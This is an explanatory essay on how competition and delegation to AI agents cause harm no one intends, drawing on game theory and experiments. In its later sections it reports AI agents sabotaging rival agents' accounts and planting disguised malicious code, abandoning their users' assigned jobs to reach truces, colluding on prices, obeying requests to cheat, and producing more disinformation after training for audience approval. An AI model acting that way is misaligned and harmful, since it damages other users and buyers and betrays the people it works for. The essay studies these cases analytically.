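Governments can end up in a contest like the one between racing teams, even when they want only safety, not a prize. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any country with a coast.

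A British army memo from 1903 shows how officials reason in this situation. Britain and Russia were both considering railways towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo warned that Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built one, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memo recommended building and, as Jervis notes, did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

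According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which affects decisions both to buy weapons and to use them. Suppose a state needs only 50 cents of defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If one side adds $10 billion, the other restores its security with $5 billion, the first answers with $2.5 billion, and the increases die out after about $20 billion in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the increases grow from $10 billion to $15 billion to $22.5 billion and keep growing, although neither side wants a larger arsenal for its own sake.

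When attack has the advantage over defence, each side also has a reason to strike first. In 1914, leaders on both sides believed that the army that moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Each side knew that the other believed this too, which gave both another reason to hurry. The leaders were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if they had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. War might still have broken out, but fear that the other side would attack first would not have added to the pressure.

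The dilemma also depends on whether others can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a state that buys weapons for attack reveals something about its plans.

AI could worsen the dilemma in both respects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that many analysts expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in cyberspace, which would increase the pressure to break into a rival's networks before a crisis begins. They also ask whether AI will make defensive and offensive acts harder to tell apart. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in a rival's, and the two projects may look the same from outside. But AI could instead favour defence if defenders can find and fix their flaws before anyone exploits them.

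Fear of a rival can also lead governments to accept technology they think is dangerous. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said he thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. An adversary could adopt the same policy in good faith. Each side would then wait for the other to move first, and a false report that one had done so might be enough to lead both to pursue the weapons.

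Better information may stop such a contest, depending on what the states want. Jervis compares the milder case to Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter will leave to chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. The fifty hospitals are in much the same position, because they all prefer calm ordering but a rumour is enough to end it. Reassurance can solve this kind of problem.

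Reassurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a dilemma of this kind. In the model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses while its rival continues loses security, so both cut safety to the lowest workable level. That conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of security, which leaves out any danger to a country from its own AI. A government that also feared losing control of its AI might be closer to Rousseau's hunters, who would cooperate if they trusted each other to do the same.

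### Costs that fall on other people

A company may take too much risk even when it has no rival. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on people who neither make nor buy it, such as the victims of fake intimate images. A company has less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace, because it faces few of the consequences.

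Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm. Only $6 million of that harm would fall on the company, through lost sales, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Running the test would leave society $20 million better off, but a company that cares only about profit will skip it because the test would leave the company $4 million worse off.

The gap between what a company can lose and the harm it can cause is widest for the largest disasters. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost far more. A company worth $50 billion stands to lose the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. One anonymous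 expert described the problem as "privatized profits but socialized harms" in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 specialists.

Cases like the skipped test are poor examples of harm without a culprit, because the company could have prevented the harm alone and a careful company would have done so. Its incentives explain its choice but don't excuse it. A harm lacks a culprit only when many companies each add a little to it. For instance, if dozens of AI products gradually make people stop trusting what they read online, withdrawing any one of them would change very little.

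When several AI companies advance at once, they have two reasons to hurry. Each gains by arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan (2026) tried to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the companies take 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

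If Gan first removes the prize for arriving ahead of the others, more than 90% of the gap between those two risks closes. If Gan first makes the companies count the whole danger they create, removing the prize closes less of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap and the externality, the danger the companies don't count, accounts for 35%. When the starting risk is 25%, the externality matters slightly more than the prize, at 56%.

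These figures illustrate an argument and do not estimate the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the prize so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The large role of competition therefore depends partly on that assumption. The model is more useful for showing that ending the race would not, by itself, make companies take into account the harm they do to others.

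### How caution can become rare

In the race model, teams become less careful in response to their rivals. An industry can also become less careful without anyone changing their mind. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. If that happens year after year, less cautious companies will make up more and more of the industry.

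Suppose careful companies start with half the market and grow by 10% a year, while careless ones grow by 20%. The careful companies' share falls to 30% after ten years and 15% after twenty. No company has changed its policy, and no single decision made the industry more careless. The change came from customers and investors moving their money, often for reasons unrelated to safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which this process can be worked out exactly. Each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each earns 59. A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. An unsafe developer earns 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one, but runs a private risk of losing everything.

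If the private risk is 30%, an unsafe developer can expect to earn about 85 against a safe rival and 48 against an unsafe one. In both cases, it does better than a safe developer would. If the more profitable approach spreads through the industry, safe development will disappear, however common it was at first. The remaining developers will earn 48 each, less than the 59 they would have earned if all had been safe.

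With a private risk of 70%, the outcome depends on how many developers are careful at the start. A developer now does best by matching its rival, whether that rival is safe or unsafe. With these payoffs, caution spreads if more than about 40% of developers start out careful and disappears if fewer do. The starting point matters in this way whenever the private risk is between about 52% and 92%. Only unsafe development lasts below that range, and only safe development lasts above it.

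Selection of this kind removes caution only if careless companies usually survive their own mistakes. They are most likely to survive when someone else bears the damage, so externalities make selection more dangerous. Selection also limits persuasion, because convincing the head of one company to slow down may only shrink that company unless enough others slow down too.

### When competition leaves safety alone

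Drug companies compete fiercely to be first to market, but they generally don't do it by skimping on testing. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, think the most plausible reason is that drug companies have to bear more of the consequences of their failures. Regulators can keep a drug off the market, injured patients can sue, and doctors and patients avoid products with a bad record. These pressures set a minimum level of safety that most people find acceptable.

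A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but buyers mostly benefit. Each company would earn more if they all kept prices high, yet each cuts its own price to win customers. Competition damages safety when precautions slow a company down and other people suffer the harm from skipping them.

Buyers can prevent this if they value safety and can recognise it. A company that sells a safer product can then charge more for it, so testing becomes part of how it competes. The company also needs to know how safe its product is, because it will spend too little on safety if it overestimates this. The advantage of being first must also not be too large. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

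Askell and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold well enough for AI. Few buyers can judge how safe a complex model is, and even its makers find its failures hard to predict. Many of the people a model may harm are not its maker's customers, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they are analysing pessimistic cases, in which being first gives a company at least a moderate advantage.

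Even then, companies may be careful if they expect others to be. Askell and colleagues model the choice as a simple game. Suppose two careful companies earn 10 each, and two careless ones earn 4 each. If only one is careful, it earns nothing and its careless rival earns 7. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects to earn 10*p* by being careful and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) by being careless. Being careful has the higher expected earnings only if *p* is above about 57%.

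Now suppose that fines and lawsuits cost a careless company 3 whatever its rival does. Its earnings drop from 7 to 4 against a careful rival and from 4 to 1 against a careless one. Being careful now earns more once *p* is above 14%, so the companies need less trust in each other. The threshold would also fall if the gains from mutual care were larger, or if a company lost less by being the only careful one. Dealing with the same rival many times helps too, because each company can build trust early and punish cheating later.

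### What the incentive account predicts

If the incentive account is right, harm with no one to blame would become more common as rivalry and the prize for winning grow, even if the AI systems and the tools for overseeing them stay the same. A company would test its models less thoroughly when a competitor is close behind than when it has a comfortable lead. People under the same pressure would also behave much as AI agents do.

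The account also predicts that restraint by one company will achieve much less than the same restraint by all. In the five-team race, one fully careful team lowered the risk of disaster by only two percentage points. Gan finds the same pattern in a different model. When one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals respond by slowing down only part of the way. If one company's restraint made a whole industry much safer, these models would be missing something important, such as customers who reward caution or rivals who copy it.

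Higher stakes can mean a larger prize or a greater danger, so they do not always lead to more harm. A larger prize encourages companies to race, while a greater danger can discourage them, provided that it threatens the companies themselves and they believe in it. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing disappears when the shared risk of disaster is high enough. On this account, the worst combination is a large prize and a danger that falls on other people or that companies underestimate.

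The number of competitors is also an imperfect guide to the risk of harm. Merging every AI company into one would end the race between them, but the merged company would still have little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Merging the companies within one country would not remove that country's fear of rival countries.

Like the delegation account, this one is easy to defend after the fact, because almost any careless decision happened under some kind of pressure. A fair test would measure the pressure before looking at the decisions, for example by recording how far a company's best model is ahead of its nearest competitor's and how much revenue depends on an early release. It would count against the account if companies with secure leads, and no fear of losing them, cut their safety testing as sharply as companies in a close race.

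## Would the harm disappear if every AI system did what its owner wanted?

The two accounts differ on what would happen if every AI system did exactly what its principal wanted. Supporters of the delegation account would expect much of the harm with no one to blame to disappear, while supporters of the incentive account would expect most of it to remain. Nobody can make real systems perfectly obedient, but researchers can use game theory to work out what would follow in simple models.

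Hardly anyone wants a shortage or a market crash, so after any disaster a critic could say that the systems involved had failed to do what their owners wanted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that misalignment, the gap between what an AI system does and what people intend, then becomes an explanation for every failure that no evidence could refute. An obedient system here therefore means one that acts as its owner would choose to act, given what everyone else is doing.

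### A game for the agents and a game for their owners

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models a group of principals who each hand their decisions to one AI agent. Each outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for what the agents pursue and one for what the principals get. A control problem occurs when an agent fails to do what its own principal wants, either because it has the wrong aims or because it lacks skill. A cooperation problem occurs when the agents each serve their principals well but produce a bad joint result.

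In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and sit in traffic.

The passengers' preferences differ from their cars', and this outcome gives them 2 and 3, a total of 5. They would have got a total of 10 if the first car had taken the beach road, which its passenger prefers. If each car shared its passenger's preferences, that outcome would be stable, because neither car would gain by switching. Better control could therefore double the passengers' total.

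Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1, to describe what can go wrong.

| Measure | What it compares | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences and its principal's | They are identical |
| Individual capability | What an agent achieves and what it could have achieved, given the others' choices | It does as well as possible |
| Collective alignment | The preferences of the different agents | They are all identical |
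| Collective capability | What the agents achieve together and the best they could achieve together | They reach the best joint result |

To measure individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first put both sets of payoffs on a common scale, because one person's 6 may mean no more than another's 3. They then subtract half the distance between the two sets from 1. Suppose the distance is the largest gap between the two ratings of any single outcome. For the first car, that gap occurs when it has the beach road to itself, which the passenger rates at 1, the top of the scale, and the car rates at −1/3. The gap is 4/3, so the car's alignment is 1/3. The second car, which nearly shares its passenger's tastes, scores 5/6.

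Collective capability, the most unusual of the four, covers any means by which agents avoid the losses their separate interests would otherwise cause, including promises, communication, norms and institutions. A treaty that companies could enforce against one another would raise the score, even if it changed nothing inside any AI system.

### What perfect control leaves behind

Even if every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its principal, the principals can still lose almost everything at stake. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two companies' agents each decide whether to respect a shared limit. If both respect it, each company gets 99. If only one breaks it, that company gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1.

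Breaking the limit always earns a company one more point, so an obedient agent breaks it. Each company ends up with 1 point instead of 99, a loss of 98 out of a possible 100. With other numbers, the loss can be made arbitrarily close to 100.

Großmann makes the same point, that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be an aligned group. Großmann also cites several experiments in which groups of agents behaved badly, but concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The mathematical result avoids this problem because it assumes perfect control.

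Giving the agents almost the same interests does not guarantee a good result either. In the best-known version of the traveller's dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value between $2 and $100. It pays both owners the lower figure, but if the claims differ, it adds $2 for the owner who claimed less and deducts $2 from the other. The two payments never differ by more than $4, so both owners gain from high claims. But if both name $100, either could get $101 by naming $99 instead. The same reasoning applies at every lower figure until both name $2. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this type to show that the loss can approach its maximum even as collective alignment approaches 1.

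Small lapses in skill can do just as much harm. For any shortfall in individual capability, however slight, there is a game in which perfect agents reach the best result for everyone, but agents with that shortfall may end up close to the worst one. The same paper therefore gives some support to the delegation account, since the harm in such a game comes from the agents' mistakes rather than their incentives.

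The main theorem brings these sources of loss together. The loss is the difference between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the one they get. With shortened names for its terms, the theorem is:

*loss* ≤ *M* + *r* × [*E* + (1 − *CC*) × *G*] + *R*

*M* is the loss from misalignment between agents and their own principals. It counts for more when the principal has more at stake, and it is zero when every agent shares its principal's preferences. *E* is the loss from the agents' individual mistakes, which is zero when each agent always makes its best reply to the others. *G* is the gap between the agents' best joint result and their worst equilibrium. *CC* is the agents' collective capability, so (1 − *CC*) × *G* is the part of that gap they may fail to close. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'.

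The remainder, *R*, covers unfair trade-offs. One agent might score a minute saved for its owner as highly as another scores a month's rent saved. The two agents could then agree on exchanges that raise their combined score but leave their owners worse off in total. *R* is zero if every agent's payoffs convert into its owner's at the same rate, or if all the agents have identical preferences.

Perfect control sets *M* and *E* to zero but leaves the rest of the sum, *r* × (1 − *CC*) × *G* + *R*, unchanged. In the example of the shared limit, *G* is 98, *CC* is 0, *r* is 1 and *R* is 0, so the formula gives exactly the 98 points that each company loses. In most games the formula gives only an upper bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

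Collective alignment sets a further limit. Each car in the road example would like to have the motorway to itself and score 6, but together they can score at most 8, not 12. Skill and goodwill cannot close this gap between the ideal and the best achievable result. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap can be large only when the players' preferences differ.

### Random games and a turf war

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which they held three of the measures at 0.9 and raised the fourth from 0 to 1. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each, and recorded the principals' average payoff over all the outcomes that agents with those scores might reach.

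The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's ceiling was a less precise guide to the actual loss in these larger games.

"Alignment" covers both an agent's alignment with its owner, which is a matter of control, and the agents' alignment with one another, which depends on whether their owners are rivals. Its importance therefore doesn't favor the delegation account. The simulation also used random numbers as payoffs, so it doesn't show how often real markets resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

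Measuring real systems in this way would be difficult. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate from a sample of outcomes than capability. Someone who only sees the agents working together cannot tell how well each would do alone, and may never see the better outcomes that the agents missed.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a rough real-world example of collective capability. Researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different new language, and did not mention the other copies. The agents assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them. Some disabled their rivals' accounts, and some wrote malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

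The researchers ran this conflict 120 times with each of several models. Most runs with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The orders were equally incompatible in every run, so the difference came from the agents.

The owners did not have perfect control here, since few would want their agent to plant malware in a colleague's project. But the truces count against the idea that obedience is enough, because the agents made peace by giving up the jobs their users had assigned them. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers let the winner take over the program.

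### Two firms decide whether to automate

Sourbut and colleagues' model leaves out several features of real delegation. Each principal has exactly one agent, so the model doesn't cover Maya's office when she ran three agents or shared one with two colleagues. Principals cannot act for themselves, step in or refuse to delegate. The model also excludes harm to anyone who is not a principal, so in the rush for drugs it would count the hospitals' surplus doses as a small loss but leave out the clinics' shortage.

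Better AI systems may leave principals worse off if the principals can choose whether to delegate. Suppose two debt-collection firms file claims in the same court, and each can either have a person review every claim or automate the work. If both keep human review, each earns 6. If only one automates, it earns 8 by filing more claims at lower cost, and the other earns 2. If both automate, their claims clog the court, and the delays reduce each firm's earnings from 7 to 4. A firm that automates also loses *d* to its own system's errors, such as claims against the wrong person.

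| | *d* = 3 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one automates | 5 for it, 2 for the other | 7 for it, 2 for the other | 8 for it, 2 for the other |
| Both automate | 1 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| What the firms do | Keep review | Automate | Automate |

When errors cost 3, a firm that automates would earn 5 instead of 6 if its rival keeps review, and 1 instead of 2 if its rival automates, so neither firm automates. Then the vendor improves the system and errors cost only 1. Automating now earns a firm 7 instead of 6 in the first case and 3 instead of 2 in the second. Both firms automate, so better delegation has cut each firm's earnings from 6 to 3.

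The change comes when *d* falls below 2. If an improvement cuts the cost of errors from 2.1 to 1.9, each firm's earnings drop from 6 to 2.1. Later improvements recover some of this loss, but even with a flawless system each firm earns only 4. People whom the old system would have sued by mistake benefit from each improvement, but they still have to wait in the same clogged court to defend themselves against any remaining claims.

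All this assumes that the court is overloaded with claims that the firms want to file. Großmann describes how such a problem can arise. Many institutions cope with demand only because submitting hundreds of applications or filings takes time and money, and AI can reduce both so much that the institution receives more than it can handle. More obedient systems would not help, because each firm is glad to have filed all its claims.

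Now suppose the systems clog the court with duplicate claims that their owners told them not to file. Perfect delegation would end the duplicates as well as the other errors. Both firms would still automate, but each would earn 7, more than it earned with human review. In this case, the delegation account is right about both what causes the harm and how to fix it.

Disobedient systems may cause some but not all of the shared damage. If their share is *f*, perfect delegation leaves each firm with 4 + 3*f*, which is better than the original 6 only if *f* is more than two-thirds. For this industry, an auditor could estimate *f* by sampling the court's backlog and checking how many claims broke the firms' instructions. Nobody has a comparable sample for advanced AI in general, and Critch and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how much of the danger would remain if each system served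 its owner well.

### When rivalry shapes the instructions

The firms in this example have fixed aims, and only their systems improve. But rivalry can also change what owners tell their agents to do. In *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985), the economist John Vickers pointed out that people may get better results from an agent whose preferences differ from their own.

Suppose a company has a market to itself and a rival is considering entering. If the rival enters, the company earns more by sharing the market than by starting a price war. The rival knows this, so it enters. But if the owner has put a manager who enjoys a fight in charge, the rival stays out, and the owner earns more than if they had made the decision themselves. Vickers opens with a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw the same logic in the use of thugs to collect extortion money.

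The combative manager scores badly on individual alignment, but the owner chose the manager for that reason, which complicates the idea of an AI system that does what its owner wants. Sourbut and colleagues do not study strategic delegation, the economists' term for how principals respond to one another's choice of agents.

Fershtman and Judd (1987) applied the idea to managers' pay in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and its price equals *a* minus their total output. Each unit costs *c* to make, and *a* − *c* = 30. A firm that makes *q* units while its rival makes *Q* therefore earns a profit of *q* × (30 − *q* − *Q*).

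A manager who maximises profit will make (30 − *Q*)/2 units. If both managers do this, each firm makes 10 units, sells each for 10 more than it costs and earns 100.

Now suppose an owner rewards sales as well as profit, so the manager acts as if each unit cost less than it does. If the reward has the same effect as a cost reduction of 6, the manager makes (36 − *Q*)/2 units. When only one owner offers this reward, that owner's firm makes 14 units and its rival cuts back to 8.

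| What the owners reward | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit alone | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first also rewards sales | 112 | 64 |
| Both also reward sales | 72 | 72 |

Each owner does better by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, so both do. Each firm then makes 12 units, and its profit falls to 72. Rewards of this size are also an equilibrium, because neither owner could gain by changing only their own. The managers follow their instructions perfectly, so the loss comes entirely from the instructions.

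In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini call this a prisoner's dilemma for the owners and show that it can disappear if managers bargain over their contracts. Firms that use AI agents would probably not escape it this way, since an agent does not negotiate its pay. But the dilemma also depends on each firm knowing what the other has told its manager to do. A firm can change an AI agent's instructions overnight without telling anyone, so it may be harder to convince a rival that the agent will stay aggressive.

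Customers benefit from the owners' loss. The price falls from 10 above cost to 6 above cost, and total output rises from 20 to 24. The buyers' surplus, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, rises from 200 to 288. Buyers gain 88 and the two firms together lose 56, so society as a whole gains 32. As in a price war, buyers benefit from the firms' collective action problem, but in a model that counts only the principals, the outcome would be a failure.

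### When obedient agents harm the customers

The result reverses when firms compete by setting prices for similar products. A price cut leads a rival to cut its price too, whereas an increase in output leads it to produce less. Fershtman and Judd find that owners competing on price therefore want less aggressive managers. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reaches the same conclusion and finds that the outcome is closer to collusion than if the managers had maximised profit, so owners gain and customers pay more.

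Software gives owners new ways to do this. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that start with high prices and then let learning algorithms set them. A low price is more profitable for each firm whatever its rival charges, so both algorithms eventually learn to charge low prices. The firms choose only how fast their algorithms learn.

In one example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and loses 1 if both are low. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 9 while the rival loses 3. Charging a low price instead of a high one earns a firm 1 more if its rival's price is high and 2 more if it is low. So when one firm's algorithm learns to charge less, the other firm has more to gain from cutting its price too. If the rival's algorithm learns at a speed of 1, a firm does best with one that learns at about 0.91, because a faster algorithm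 would end the period of high prices too soon.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in some markets of this type both firms will settle on algorithms of moderate speed, even though faster ones are available. But if undercutting is worth more against a high-priced rival than a low-priced one, each firm always gains by speeding up. A regulator who checked only final prices would see no difference between the two kinds of market, since both eventually become competitive.

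In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents kept prices up without being designed to. Researchers put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, gave them all the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, these agents had high collective capability and served their principals well. That model leaves out the buyers, who would bear any harm.

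Having people in charge may change the result. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to run competing firms. One group set prices themselves, a second could hand pricing to an algorithm that had learned to collude, and a third received the algorithm's advice but could override it. Prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. Unlike Anthropic's agents, which set every price themselves, these volunteers could turn the algorithm down or ignore its advice.

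## What do experiments show when delegation and incentives are varied separately?

Normann and colleagues gave all their volunteers the same market and changed only whether, and how, they could hand pricing to an algorithm. Any difference in prices between the groups must therefore come from delegation or chance. Other researchers have done the reverse, keeping the degree of delegation the same and changing the incentives of people or AI systems. Few of the researchers who ran either kind of experiment were thinking about harms with no one to blame.

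### Same pay, different ways to delegate

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Each of 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six always paid best. Some typed the reports themselves. Others wrote a rule for each roll, such as reporting a 5 whenever the die showed a 2. A third group picked one of three sets of example reports to train a simple program, and a fourth set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

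Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among the rule writers, 50% among those who picked training examples and 15% among those who used the dial. A repeat with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures. The pay was identical throughout, so incentives alone cannot explain the differences. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as liars, and that a dial lets them ask for profit without explicitly asking for a lie.

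The 15% figure could reflect carelessness. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the rule writers' dishonesty, because they had to enter each false number themselves.

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked this of machines more than of humans. But when told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this game and a second one about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, even though refusing cost them money. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and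 current ones may refuse more often.

The experiments support the delegation account's claim that handing over a task can produce harm that people would not have done themselves. But there is usually still someone to blame. Anyone who turned the dial towards profit in Köbis and colleagues' study could have left it on accuracy, and their false reports would have disappeared. The study also held the incentive fixed rather than removing it, and nobody would have bothered to cheat if a six had paid no more than a one.

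### When the delegators share the loss

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) suggests that delegation made people behave better in a group game. Each of six players starts with 40 tokens and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, all six keep what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. A player who gives 2 every round contributes a fair share and has 20 left.

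Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target (67%). When each player instead chose one of five ready-made agents, 13 of 15 groups did (87%), and when players set their own agent's rules, seven of eight did (88%). Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating commits players to a plan, because an agent keeps following its rules when a person might get angry at a selfish partner and stop giving.

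This evidence is weak because there were so few groups. If delegation made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the 12 groups and the other 23 would still turn up about one time in five. The 12 groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not assign people at random to play in person or through an agent.

A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), complicated this result. The 460 participants, recruited online, played in groups of four, and groups that missed a target of 80 tokens faced a 50% risk of losing everything. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target (84%), compared with 42 of the 71 that used agents (59%). The gap was widest when players could give any whole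 number of tokens from 0 to 4, with 91% of the groups playing for themselves succeeding and about half of the delegating groups. When the choices were 0, 2 and 4, as in the earlier study, success rates did not differ significantly.

The delegators gave something in more rounds, and after a failed first game they raised their contributions in a second one, so they were not more selfish than people who played in person. Their groups missed the target because nobody could adjust an agent once play had begun. Someone playing in person can see in the eighth round that the pot is low and put in more. A delegating group could end up a few tokens short even if everyone in it had meant to succeed.

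This is closer to harm with no one to blame than the die rolls were. A slightly more generous agent could have closed a small gap, but none of the owners could have known that when they set the rules. They had lost control, in Critch and Krueger's sense.

However, some groups may have failed on purpose. A player who gives nothing in a failing group can expect to keep 4 tokens when the risk is 90%, but 20 when it is 50%, the same amount a fair contributor keeps in a successful group. The later study therefore gave people less reason to cooperate. It also used smaller groups and ran online, so the difference between the two results could have several causes.

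### Why the results point in opposite directions

People who cheated on the die rolls took money from the researchers' budget, or from a charity in the tax game, whereas a selfish player in the collective game risked losing everything along with the rest of the group. The instructions also differed, since the dial let people ask for profit in general terms while players in the collective game had to choose or write rules for exact contributions. Vague instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because honesty about the die rolls fell by 20 points even among people who wrote explicit rules.

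Delegation may simply make people stick to what they planned in advance. When people report for themselves, the discomfort of typing in a lie holds some of them back. In the collective game, players are more likely to feel anger and mistrust, which lead them to give less. An agent removes these feelings, so it would increase lying in the die-roll game and giving in the collective game. Giving players in the collective game a dial from "protect the group" to "maximize my profit" would show how much the results depend on the instructions.

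*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that payoffs hardly changed when people could secretly let a language model decide for them in games with a partner, which they did in about 41% of cases. Payoffs were 0.71 on the study's index, compared with 0.69 when everyone knew that the partner was human. The average effect of delegation may therefore mean little unless we know the game and how people give their instructions.

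### When the same market allows several outcomes

We might expect delegation to matter most where incentives do not determine the outcome. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) created such a market in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. Participants used a dashboard to design a pricing algorithm, which then competed with another participant's algorithm for 50 periods. Prices could range from 2 to 10, and the cheaper seller won each sale. Both sellers charging the same price can be a Nash equilibrium at any of those prices, so incentives alone do not determine whether buyers pay 2 or 10.

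Hillenbrand and colleagues kept this market fixed and changed the dashboard. Different versions warned against price wars, offered advice from a chatbot or supplied ready-made strategies. Most of the changes raised prices, mainly because people started with higher prices and chose more forgiving rules. Average prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a strategy of copying the rival's behaviour. When language models designed the algorithms instead of people, models that reason step by step before answering charged substantially more than the human participants, while models without this ability settled on low prices.

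Normann and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment where volunteers could use a pricing algorithm. The algorithm kept its price at the most profitable level for both sellers as long as the rival did the same, and responded to a price cut by charging a low price. In the first of five games, prices were highest where people could let the algorithm take over pricing completely. In later games prices fell, as people learned to undercut the algorithm or override its advice, and fewer of them chose to use it.

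These pricing experiments suggest that the design of a purchasing agent could make the hospitals switch from calm ordering to a rush, as the rumour did, with no change in anyone's incentives. But a company that sells such a tool and steers its customers towards higher prices knows what it is doing, so it might deserve blame.

### Same systems, different pressure

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, varied the goal instead. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the version they preferred, and the models were then trained on the winners. In the training version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the output for harmful content.

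| Share of output with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
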